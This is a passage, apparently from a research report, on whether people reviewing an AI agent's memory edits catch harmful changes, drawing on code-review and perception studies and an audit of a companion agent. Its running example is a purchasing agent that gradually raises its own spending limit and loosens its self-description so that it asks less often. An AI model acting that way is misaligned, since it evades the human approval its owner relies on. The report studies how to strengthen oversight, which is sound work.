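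Asking about fewer edits might help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which asks more often can be less safe, because a reviewer approves on the three-hundredth request what they would have stopped on the fifth. Anthropic's two refusal rates allow a rough comparison. If they held for memory, a gate that showed every edit to a tired reviewer would stop 5% of the bad ones, while a gate that forwarded only a few edits to a fresh reviewer would stop 17% of the bad ones it forwarded. The second gate would stop more bad edits overall if it forwarded at least 30% of them, though most would get through with either gate.

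Yan's experiment suggests that people approve many actions that go too far, even when a good filter chooses what they review. In one version, a model handled eight safe actions itself and sent participants the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than those who judged all 18 actions. In another version, participants wrote standing rules in advance for things like spending and deleting. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. Participants reported high control in every version, including the one that blocked least, so a user's sense of control over an agent's memory isn't much evidence that approval is working.

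Companies that make coding agents have responded by taking people out of most approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's Codex, a separate agent can now decide on actions that would take the coding agent outside its protected workspace. A model could screen memory edits in the same way, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But the argument for versioned memory is that it keeps people in control of what the agent pursues, and a model can't determine from the text alone whether Priya wants a higher spending limit.

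The most plausible remaining design combines human review before some writes with periodic checks of the whole store. Changes to limits, approvals and the agent's description of itself would wait for a person to review them, ordinary facts would be saved immediately, and someone would compare the store with an approved baseline every month or so. Some entries would still be misclassified. For example, the note about finance and the £900 desk would be saved as an ordinary fact, and the agent could use it to justify its actions for a month before anyone reviewed it.

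## What research on software code review predicts

None of the memory studies so far measured how often people catch a harmless-looking change to an agent's goals. The most similar well-studied task is code review, in which a programmer reads a colleague's changes as a diff, usually before they are merged into the main code. Researchers have observed, surveyed and tested code reviewers for decades, and in some experiments they planted a flaw and counted how many reviewers found it.

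### What reviewers look for and what they comment on

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) describes how teams at Microsoft reviewed code. Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. Only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly simple slips in logic such as a forgotten special case. Comments suggesting tidier or more readable code were twice as common as comments about defects.

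The count alone doesn't prove that reviewers missed anything, since the code may have contained few defects. But some of the developers complained that reviewers comment on formatting because it's easy. Many said the hardest part of a review is working out why someone made the change. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know a file give different feedback on it, usually deeper. A memory reviewer could likewise correct the wording of "Skip the second quote when a supplier is reliable" without asking who decides which suppliers are reliable.

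*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on logs of nine million changes at Google, interviews with 12 employees, and a survey of 44 engineers about a change each had recently sent for review. The median change is 24 lines long. Review usually involves one reviewer and typically takes less than four hours. All 44 engineers called code review valuable in general, but only two said that the comments on their recent change had found a bug. One of the company's first employees said that Google introduced review mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand.

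Programmers value code review partly for teaching, shared style and knowing what colleagues are doing. Some of these benefits carry over to agent memory, because someone who reads an agent's edits learns what it has stored even if they catch no errors. But programmers' satisfaction with review is poor evidence that a similar process would stop a change in an agent's aims.

### Whether reviewed code has fewer defects

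In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) looked for a link between review and defects in four releases of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects fixed in the six months after release. They fitted a linear model that controlled for other likely causes of defects, such as the component's size, its earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it.

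The share of changes that went through review helped explain defects in two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted at least one defect in a typical component if reviewers had seen less than 60% of its changes. But reviewing every change did not guarantee that a component was free of defects. Of the 254 components with defects in that release, 87% had a review for every change, compared with 90% of all components.

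How people reviewed changes also seemed to matter. In all three releases with enough data, fully reviewed components had more defects when more of their changes were approved without discussion. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five extra defects in components where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes.

These are correlations, and they may not be robust. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) replicated a study of this kind and added data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review depended heavily on which other variables were in the model, and models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, and such files go on to have more.

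The research on whole projects suggests that a complete list of approvals is weak evidence of careful review. When Priya clicks "approve" on an edit to the purchasing agent's memory, the record looks the same whether or not she thought about it. The research also doesn't establish that approving every memory edit makes an agent safer.

### How many reviewers miss a planted flaw

Experiments with known flaws give clearer answers. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people, most working in software, review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays. Eighty reviewed code open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types a database command into an input field. The other 66 reviewed code that failed to check the range of a number, so users could benefit by entering a negative amount. The instructions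 didn't mention security. After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again.

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 people another code change to review, this one with two flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers gave one group ordinary instructions. They asked another group to focus on security and gave it a definition of a vulnerability.

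| Planted flaw | Found with ordinary instructions | Found with a security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%), counting both attempts |
| Missing check on a number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%), counting both attempts |
| Password in the error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

In the 2022 paper, a short instruction had a large effect, roughly tripling the chance that reviewers found the outdated password protection, according to its table. The paper describes prompted reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Two other groups got the same instruction plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or one with seven questions chosen to fit the code. Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement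 over the instruction alone.

The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code that they would never have to maintain, so they may have been less careful than at work. The experiments measured whether people found the flaws, but a prompt that makes reviewers more suspicious could also increase false alarms.

The difference between the two flaws in the 2021 experiment matters most for agent memory. Both came from failing to check user input, but many programmers know the pattern of SQL injection from textbooks, and several participants said they recognised it immediately. A loosened limit in an agent's memory has no such familiar pattern, so it is closer to the other flaw, a missing check on a number, which 45 of the 66 reviewers never found.

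Many reviewers who missed a flaw said they had been looking at other aspects of the code. Eight comments about the missing check came from people who had mistaken another planted bug for the vulnerability. Similarly, Priya might correct a wrong phone number in a batch of edits, feel that she has done her job, and approve the rest.

### Order, size and speed

Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 sets of changes from 138 open-source projects and found that files shown later received fewer comments, even after controlling for factors such as the number of changed lines. They then asked 106 people to review five files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. For about half of the reviewers, they swapped the positions of the two bugs.

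One bug was a discount rule that left out some customers. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The difference was smaller for the other bug, 52% against 43%, and could have been chance. More than 70% of participants believed the bugs' position had made no difference to them.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same pattern in 330,343 sets of changes from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next set of changes to it included a bug fix. By that measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a bug, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position. The effect is very small, and the measure is crude because it marks more than half of all files as buggy.

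They also found, more usefully, that each additional file in a review lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Suppose an entry has an even chance of drawing a comment when Priya reviews five edits a week. If memory reviews followed the same pattern, its chance in a monthly review of 22 edits would be roughly one in six.

Medium-sized changes were safer than the smallest ones, though. Rahman and colleagues found hidden bugs in over 60% of files when a change covered two or three files, 35.1% when it covered ten, and over 59% when it covered more than 20. They suggest that a tiny change gives reviewers too little context. Developers may also make many small changes to code that is already causing trouble, and the study can't separate these explanations.

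The best-known numerical limits on code review come from Smart Bear, a company that sells review software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises Smart Bear's study of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, who used Smart Bear's tool. It recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at once, and never more than 400, at under 500 lines an hour and for no longer than about an hour.

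The size limits are based on reviewers finding fewer defects per thousand lines in larger changes. But nobody knew how many defects each change contained, and the larger ones might have had more routine code with less to find. The limits are reasonable rules of thumb, but they don't show the size at which a reviewer's attention fails. Five short memory entries are far below them, though consolidating a large store could easily exceed them.

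The Cisco study also found that reviewers reported hardly any defects when authors had added notes explaining their changes before the review. Authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author mentioned. After reading a sample of 300 such reviews, the company favoured the first explanation. An agent's commit message could have either effect, and a study of human authors can't show which.

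### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Code review is changing as AI produces more of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 2,135 code repositories from organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the changes showed traces of AI use. This is plausibly because reviewers have more to read and give each line less attention. But comments are only a proxy for attention, and better code would also need fewer of them.

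Labelling code as AI-written may not make people more critical of it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, participants reviewed human-written code with planted faults, some of it labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. They spent more time on the labelled code but didn't scrutinise it differently. A note telling Priya that the agent wrote an entry might therefore slow her down without helping her find the problem.

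Another option is to have a model review the change first. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code with or without a ready-made automated review. Those who had one kept 89% of the issues it raised and looked mostly at the lines it pointed to, but found no more of the serious problems than those who worked unaided. If a model flags two of Priya's 22 edits, she will probably read those two carefully, which helps only if those are the edits with problems.

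AI reviewers have weaknesses too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that automated reviewers handle simple changes more reliably than ones that require a broad understanding of the code. A memory edit can be simple to read and still require a broad understanding of the memory store, as when a new rule for urgent orders weakens an older spending limit.

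A model that reviews an agent's work may also share the agent's blind spots. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises this possibility but can't test it, because its data don't identify the models or the true defects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists questions about human review for future research, including reviewer fatigue, excessive trust in automation, and which supporting evidence helps people review AI-written code.

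### Where memory differs from code

Code reviewers are rarely the only safeguard. Google runs automated tests and style checks on each change and shows the results to the reviewer. In their 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues told participants to assume that the code ran and passed its tests. Reviewers can then concentrate on problems the automated checks missed. An agent's memory is prose, which no compiler checks for errors. If "Reorder toner without asking" is missing its caveat about the second-floor printer, it still loads normally.

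Code also often has a specification. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, a comment above the faulty discount rule listed which customers should get which discount, so a careful reader could check the rule against it. A reviewer can't check a memory entry this way unless someone has kept an approved baseline or the original instruction. The entry's effect also depends on the model that reads it and the agent's tools, while a line of code usually does the same thing given the same inputs.

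The comparison of reviewers' knowledge is less one-sided. Programmers at Google normally need approval from someone responsible for the code they change. But Priya may never have seen the session that led to an edit, and nobody may have read the dozens of sessions behind a consolidation. When reviewers at Microsoft didn't understand a change, they went to talk to its author in 20 to 40% of cases. Priya can ask the agent, but it may make up a plausible reason. On the other hand, she knows the office and what she wants from it better than most participants in the experiments knew the code.

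Consolidation is the hardest case. It resembles a large refactor, in which programmers reorganise code without intending to change what it does. Google encourages small changes but makes an exception for automated refactoring and large deletions. The exception makes sense for code because refactoring tools follow fixed rules and tests can catch many of their mistakes, but a model that rewrites memory follows no such rules. The studies above show that reviewers examine large changes less closely, though none tested refactors separately.

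Memory's main advantage over code is that it's short and in plain language. The code changes in Braz and colleagues' experiment were 137 to 160 lines long, while a memory edit is often a single sentence. Most of the prompted reviewers who still missed the outdated password protection blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, whereas Priya needs no training to understand what a second quote is. But brevity can also make an edit seem too trivial to review. The engineers at Google who were least satisfied with a review had often submitted a change of one word or two lines.

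These differences make it risky to apply the detection rates directly to memory review. Priya might well do better than the code reviewers at catching an obvious change, such as a deleted instruction to ask before spending. She would probably do worse at catching an edit that sounds sensible and changes the agent's aims only in combination with other entries, because she has fewer tests and less context.

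### Practices worth trying on memory

Some practices from code review would take little effort to adopt. The last column of the table covers the memory products and studies described so far.

| Practice | Evidence from code review | Tried on memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Review small batches of related edits | Large reviews spread attention thinly, but the smallest changes weren't the safest | Yes, in several products and MemoSync, but without comparing batch sizes |
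| Ask an explicit question about limits and approvals | Security prompts had large effects in two experiments | No |
| Show protected entries first | Position affected detection of one of two planted bugs | No, though one untested framework would protect such entries from contradictory edits |
| Show the source of each edit beside it | Reviewers struggle most with the reason for a change | Partly: Memory Bank stores extracted statements, and one small trial gave auditors linked evidence |
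| Choose a reviewer who knows the background | Programmers report deeper feedback from people who know the code | Partly: MemoSync users reviewed memories from their own work |
| Separate rewording from changes in meaning | Indirect, from the trouble people have with large changes | No |

The explicit question has the best experimental support. A general request to check the edits carefully would probably help less, because the successful prompts told people what kind of problem to look for. For the purchasing agent, the question could be "Can the agent now spend, skip or decide anything that it couldn't before?" Priya would have to answer it for each edit and for the whole batch, since two entries that look harmless separately can together loosen a limit.

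Putting protected entries first takes almost no effort, but it leaves other entries at the end, where they get less scrutiny. The entry about the £900 desk, as an ordinary fact, would probably be near the bottom of the list, where Priya would be least likely to wonder whether the agent might treat it as permission. Software could vary the order of the unprotected entries so that the same kind doesn't always come last.

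Reviewers need some context to judge a small batch of edits. If the agent has changed both the threshold for a second quote and the rule for urgent orders, Priya should see the two edits together, with the conversation that prompted them. When the agent consolidates entries, software could group each new entry with the old ones it replaced and list deleted conditions separately. Priya could then make a series of small comparisons instead of reviewing one large rewrite, provided the software matches the entries correctly.

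The planted-flaw experiments would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give participants a month of ordinary memory edits, including one that loosens a limit, and explicitly ask half of them whether any edit did so. They could then repeat the test with the same loosening split across several edits.

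## Whether people notice slow changes across many edits

When the purchasing agent raised its limit from $500 to $2,675 in 12 steps, its reviewer saw every edit but applied a fixed 20% tolerance. A real person might have noticed by June that the limit kept rising. Evidence on how likely that is has to come from experiments with photographs, jars of pennies and baggage screening.

### Three ways to let drift through

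A reviewer can miss an edit altogether, perhaps by skimming a long batch. A reviewer can also read an edit that raises a limit from $500 to $575 and accept it because the increase is small and prices have gone up. Or the reviewer can accept every edit for a decent reason without realising that they all go the same way. A reviewer who missed the trend might be alarmed to see January's limit next to December's, while one who thinks the agent should have more freedom wouldn't mind.

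These mistakes need different remedies. Smaller batches should reduce the number of missed edits, but they don't help a reviewer who reads carefully but is too lenient. That reviewer needs a clearer idea of what the owner would refuse. A reviewer who can't see the trend needs to see the old version, which a baseline diff shows. Most of the relevant experiments test only one of these mistakes, and people sometimes cite them as evidence about another.

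### Gradual changes in photographs

People are bad at seeing a change that happens slowly in front of them. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed and asked them to click on it. In one experiment an object, such as the chimney of a house, appeared or vanished, and in another an object or area changed colour.

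Some participants watched the first picture dissolve into the second over 12 seconds. Others saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the second picture. A control group saw one picture replace the other instantly, and another group saw only one picture and guessed what might change.

| | Found added or removed objects | Found colour changes |
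|---|---|---|
| Instant replacement | 97% | 92% |
| Blank screen in between | 57% | 41% |
| Gradual change | 64% | 31% |
| Guessing from one picture | 16% | 20% |

The groups were small, with 9 to 13 people each. The difference between the gradual change and the blank screen was not statistically significant for objects and only just significant for colours. Simons and colleagues suspected that people notice a half-faded object because it looks wrong, while every colour along the way looks normal. A spending limit is like the colours in this respect, because a value such as $661 looks normal too. The study also found that larger changes were no easier to find.

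The experiment applies better to someone who occasionally opens the current memory file and looks for anything unusual than to someone who reads diffs. A diff marks where the text changed, so its reader doesn't have to search.

To notice a trend, readers of diffs still have to remember earlier versions. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) showed people a 20-second video in which a large central area changed colour over 16 seconds. They then covered the area and asked whether a comparison picture matched its last appearance. People had a precise memory of the most recent colours, but it faded quickly. They also had a longer-lasting memory that was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. Frey and colleagues conclude that comparing the two memories probably wouldn't have revealed the change.

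A reviewer who approves a rise from $2,326 to $2,675 in December could be in the same position, seeing November's limit clearly but remembering January's only vaguely. However, a round number like $500 is easier to remember than a shade of green, and the reviewer can write it down.

One participant in a pilot study by Simons and colleagues got around the difficulty of noticing slow changes by studying the picture at the start, closing her eyes until the end and then looking again. Frey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people failed to notice a scene slowly rotating but did notice when it went back to the first view. Both cases suggest that people can see the total change if they see the first and last views one right after the other. However, in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (2024), Frey and colleagues say that slow change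 blindness has not been researched extensively.

### Pennies in a jar

The experiment most like memory review is also the least trustworthy. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed 76 people pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the jar's value, and asked them to approve or reject each estimate. To approve one, participants signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true value.

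Half the people saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups then saw identical estimates for the last six rounds. The people who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of these, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump.

Participants earned 4% of each estimate they approved. The computer checked one approval in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was too far out. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, so some people may have gambled on figures they knew were wrong. To examine this, a second study had 74 people estimate the jar's contents themselves after 12 rounds of approvals. The average guess was $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump. If these figures were sound, they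 would mean that the gradual rise had shifted people's own judgement, though by much less than the estimates they approved had risen.

The figures now deserve almost no weight. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and the replication did not confirm the original results. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's joint papers, that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. The site records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data.

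Many Co-Authors began after Harvard placed Gino on leave in June 2023 and requested the retraction of four articles she co-authored, citing concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. A result can also fail to replicate without misconduct, and this failure doesn't show that people are good at catching gradual inflation.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* gives another reason to doubt the idea of a slippery slope. In its four experiments, people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when the chance came abruptly than when they had worked up to it through minor ones. The experiments tested people's own conduct, whereas a reviewer judges someone else's, but they show that small steps don't always make a large one easier to accept.

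### Rare edits among harmless ones

If the purchasing agent makes five memory edits a week, the 12 that raise its limit are less than 5% of the year's 260. People often miss things that turn up this rarely. In the best-known experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss it.

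Unlike the penny result, this one has held up well. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when these appear in 10% of trials or fewer. The low refusal rate in Anthropic's test of permission prompts fits this pattern, although boredom and low stakes could also explain it.

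*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect particularly stubborn. Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

A memory product could try something similar by occasionally giving reviewers a practice batch with several bad edits, then showing them the answers. It is unclear whether this is worth the trouble. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case. A second reviewer might be simpler for the few entries that set limits.

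People can also become stricter when what they are looking for becomes rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which ones were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. By analogy, a reviewer who sees hardly any bad edits might begin to object to borderline ones, such as a 15% rise in a spending limit.

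Which effect is stronger in memory review may depend on the size of the batch. Baggage screeners search a cluttered picture and can fail to look at the target. In the dot task, people see each dot plainly and only have to decide what to call it. Reviewing a consolidation that changes 200 lines is more like screening a bag, while reviewing a single edit in an approval window is more like judging a dot.

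Feedback may matter as well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis on the subject. Memory reviewers get very little feedback, so if Priya approves a bad edit in March, she will probably never find out that it was bad.

### Twelve chances to catch the drift

Drift has one disadvantage for whoever benefits from it, which is that the reviewer gets many chances to stop it. If the reviewer catches each edit with probability $p$, and each chance is independent of the others, the probability of catching at least one of $n$ edits is

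$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

The middle column below shows the result for 12 edits. The last column shows the probability of catching three or more, which might be enough to make someone suspect a pattern.

| Chance of catching each edit | At least one of 12 | At least three of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.6% | 74.7% |
| 10% | 71.8% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 21.5% | 0.2% |

A reviewer who misses most small edits can still catch at least one in a long series. Suppose a reviewer would stop a single jump from $500 to $2,675 90% of the time. Splitting the jump into 12 edits of about 15% each makes it more likely to get through only if the reviewer catches each edit less than 17.5% of the time. The catch rate could easily be that low when each rise comes with a sensible reason, but this isn't certain.

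The bigger problem with the table is that it assumes the chances of catching each edit are independent. If three reviewers in ten object to any increase in a limit and the other seven accept any increase of 15%, the chance of catching each edit is still 30%. But if the same reviewer sees all 12 edits, the chance of an objection during the year is also 30%, well below the 98.6% calculated by assuming independence.

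How wrong the assumption is depends on the kind of mistake. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A distracted reviewer could miss every bad edit in one sitting, but is unlikely to be distracted at the crucial moment in all 12 monthly sittings. So for edits that people overlook, the table may be roughly right if the edits arrive in separate reviews.

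By contrast, a reviewer who thinks 15% is reasonable in February will probably still think so in March, and may even be more certain, because each approval sets a precedent for the next. Extra chances to notice the change also help little if the reviewer compares each limit only with the one before it.

A reviewer can also reject individual edits without recognising the trend. Suppose the reviewer rejects the increase in May because the agent gave a weak reason, and accepts the other 11. The limit ends the year at $2,326 instead of $2,675. A reviewer who rejects four of the 12 still ends up with a limit of $1,530, about three times the original, and may feel that the process is working well.

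People also reject harmless edits. A reviewer who rejects one harmless edit in ten will reject at least one in a series of 12 such edits 71.8% of the time. A study that counted any rejection as a catch would record that this reviewer had noticed a drift that wasn't there.

### What a planted-drift study would look like

None of the studies described so far planted slow drift in an agent's memory and measured whether people detected it. The closest evidence comes from *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), in which blinded reviewers judged entries one at a time and said they would keep 80.4% of harmful memory writes and 88.7% of clean ones.

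A study of drift would have to give each participant a long history to review. Participants could play the owner of a small firm with a purchasing agent. They would first read a page about the firm, including why the owner wants to approve large orders, and then review the agent's edits in 12 sittings of 20 edits each. The sittings should be a few days apart, so that people have time to forget. In each sitting, one edit would change the entry on spending, which makes these edits 5% of the total. The histories would differ only in what those 12 edits do:

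| History | The 12 edits | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | A 15% rise each time | $2,675 |
| Single jump | Eleven harmless rewordings and one large rise | $2,675 |
| No trend | Rises of 15% alternating with cuts that cancel them | $500 |

The final limits assume the participant approves every edit. The history with a single jump would show how well people catch the same change made all at once. The history without a trend would measure false alarms, because its edits are the same size but don't add up to a larger change. Half of the participants with each history would see only the incremental diff, and the other half would also see a baseline diff.

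That makes six groups. Distinguishing a 50% detection rate from a 30% rate takes roughly 90 people per group by the usual statistical standards, so the study would need about 550 people. Each person could take part only once, because the questions at the end reveal what the study is about. Frey and colleagues likewise gave each participant only one critical trial.

The researchers would distinguish the three mistakes by asking questions after the last sitting. They would first ask whether what the agent may do without asking had changed at all over the whole period, and then ask for the original and current limits. Finally, they would show both versions of the entry and ask whether the participant would have agreed to the change in a single step.

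A reviewer who doesn't recall any edits to the limit probably overlooked them, though they may have read them and forgotten. A reviewer who knows the limit has risen fivefold and is happy with it either has a lenient standard or understood the owner's wishes differently. The question is mainly about reviewers who approved every step but object when they see the two versions together.

These answers need a check, because a person who has just approved 12 increases has a motive to defend them. A separate group that hadn't reviewed any of the edits could read the same page about the firm and judge the original and final entries. If most of that group also accepted a limit of $2,675, the edit history wouldn't contain a harmful change, and the researchers would have to choose a different history.

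Participants should also have something to lose, unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Researchers could pay them from the firm's profits and let the agent place orders between sittings under whatever limit the participants had approved. Bad purchases would then cost them money, as in a real office. But the losses would draw attention to the limit, so some participants should see no consequences until the end.

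A change to a numerical limit is easy to notice when $500 appears beside $2,675. A harder case would spread the loosening over 12 entries, for example by deleting the toner caveat in one edit and extending one supplier's exception to all suppliers in another. A baseline diff might help much less there, because the reviewer would still have to work out the combined effect of a dozen small wording changes.

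## Checking an agent's description of itself

A reviewer who can't work out the combined effect of a dozen small edits might read only the agent's self-description, since it sets out the agent's role and values. The description deserves close reading because it can affect everything the agent does. But the agent may have written it, and a reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether it is true.

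### A report and an instruction in one sentence

Agent software tends to give the self-description a privileged place. Letta loads persona.md on every turn. Nous Research's Hermes agent puts a similar file, SOUL.md, first in the system prompt, with no surrounding instructions on how to interpret it. *L3M* (2026), which describes another agent system, calls the persona the highest-privilege text an agent reads.

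The body of Letta's current example of persona.md is two sentences long:

```
I am a Letta agent. I remember durable preferences and improve with use.
```

The second sentence could be a report about the agent, which is true if and only if the software keeps people's preferences and the agent's work improves. It could also be an instruction to look out for lasting preferences and save them. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* combines the two in its default description of this entry, which holds details of the agent's persona, "guiding how you behave and respond".

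The two readings call for different repairs. If a report is wrong, someone should correct the text, but if the agent disobeys an instruction, someone should correct the agent. Suppose the office's purchasing agent placed two urgent orders in May without asking Priya, and a consolidation then made this edit:

```
- I keep costs down and ask before I spend.
+ I keep costs down and usually ask before I spend.
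```

The new line describes the agent's behavior more accurately than the old one, but it also loosens a limit, because the agent will read it as an instruction before every later order. If the agent then asks less often, a later edit could change "usually" to "sometimes". A reviewer who checked only for accuracy would approve every such edit, because each would be accurate at the time.

There is some evidence that an agent's description of itself affects how it acts. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini five ambiguous work tasks, such as deciding whether to approve a vendor contract, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. Replacing a self-description that emphasised caution and uncertainty with one that emphasised quick, decisive answers raised the score for decisiveness from 2.0 to 7.0.

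Some self-descriptions can become true because the agent reads them. An agent that reads "I am concise" will probably write shorter answers, but reading "I remember durable preferences" can't fix a fault in the software that stores those preferences.

### The Lita audit

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) found such a fault in their own companion agent, Lita. Nine of their colleagues used it in Japanese on Slack for about a month. Lita starts conversations itself, and its designers meant it to remember its users, learn their habits and change through contact with them.

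Lita had three layers of lasting memory. Long-term memory held facts about each user. The user model held up to three observations of each user's habits in each of four categories. The self-narrative held up to 50 first-person notes about what Lita had noticed in itself.

Every entry in the user model and the self-narrative started with a confidence of 0.3. When a new observation matched an existing entry, the accumulation step was supposed to raise that entry's confidence by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate, so that repeated observations would outlast passing ones.

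The audit compared Lita's self-description with its users' judgements and the software's records. Ikeda gave the self-narrative to Claude Opus 4.6, which drafted a short self-portrait and seven statements about Lita's character, and then revised them. The nine users rated how well each statement matched the agent they had met. Ikeda and Ishikawa later examined the source code and the log of all 839 writes to memory.

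| Layer | Entries written | Entries kept | Accumulation ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 253 | 253 | Yes |
| User model | 402 | 106 | No |
| Self-narrative | 184 | 50 | No |

The software split each entry at its spaces and matched two entries if they shared at least three words. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as a single long word and never found a match. Confidence stayed at 0.3 for every entry in both layers. The design also included a weekly consolidation of the self-narrative, but the deployed program never started it.

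All confidences were equal, so the software couldn't distinguish established observations from passing ones and deleted the oldest whenever it needed space. The user model discarded 73.6% of its observations. It kept 12 of 61 about the person who talked to Lita most, and 10 of 15 about the person who talked least.

The users' ratings showed little sign of this. "Remembered what we talked about before" averaged 66.7% of the scale, and "understood my interests" averaged 50%, the midpoint. Users agreed with the four statements about Lita's style 72% of the time, but with the three about how it related to people only 22% of the time.

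The audit marks each claim as supported if the records are evidence for it, contradicted if they are evidence against it, or unresolved if they are inconclusive or nobody checked. The table shows five of the claims, with average ratings as a percentage of the scale.

| Claim about Lita | Users' rating | Records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Sound-related words in 18.2% of messages Lita initiated, against 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
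| Remembers past conversations | 66.7% | All 253 facts kept, 39 retrieved more than once | Supported |
| Understands the user's interests | 50.0% | Most observations discarded, confidence never raised | Designed accumulation contradicted, understanding by other routes unresolved |
| Changes through its conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | Consolidation never ran | Designed consolidation contradicted, change by other routes unresolved |
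| Finds meaning in small things | 80.6% | Not checked | Unresolved |

The records show only that Lita didn't learn in the way its designers intended. It could still draw on the 106 observations that survived, so it may have understood its users to some extent.

The evidence from users is thin. The 22% figure is about 6 of 27 ratings, all from colleagues of the researchers. Seven of the nine users usually talked to Lita for less than five minutes at a time, which could explain the low ratings for the relationship. The questionnaire was anonymous, so nobody could compare a person's ratings with what Lita had stored about them. The study also covered only one model and one language. These limits matter much less for the software fault, which Ikeda and Ishikawa established from the code and complete logs.

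### What a plausible edit is evidence of

Reading the self-narrative didn't reveal the fault. Ikeda worked from two copies of it in April 2026 while preparing the seven statements, and the fault was discovered four months later. Users could list what Lita had stored about them, but a list of current entries doesn't show how many the software has discarded. A version history could have shown 184 additions and no merges, though only a reviewer who knew to expect merges would have found this odd.

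A diff to a self-description is therefore evidence about the text. Checking whether the text is true takes other evidence, and the kind depends on the claim. Suppose the purchasing agent adds these lines:

```
+ I get better prices than I did in spring.
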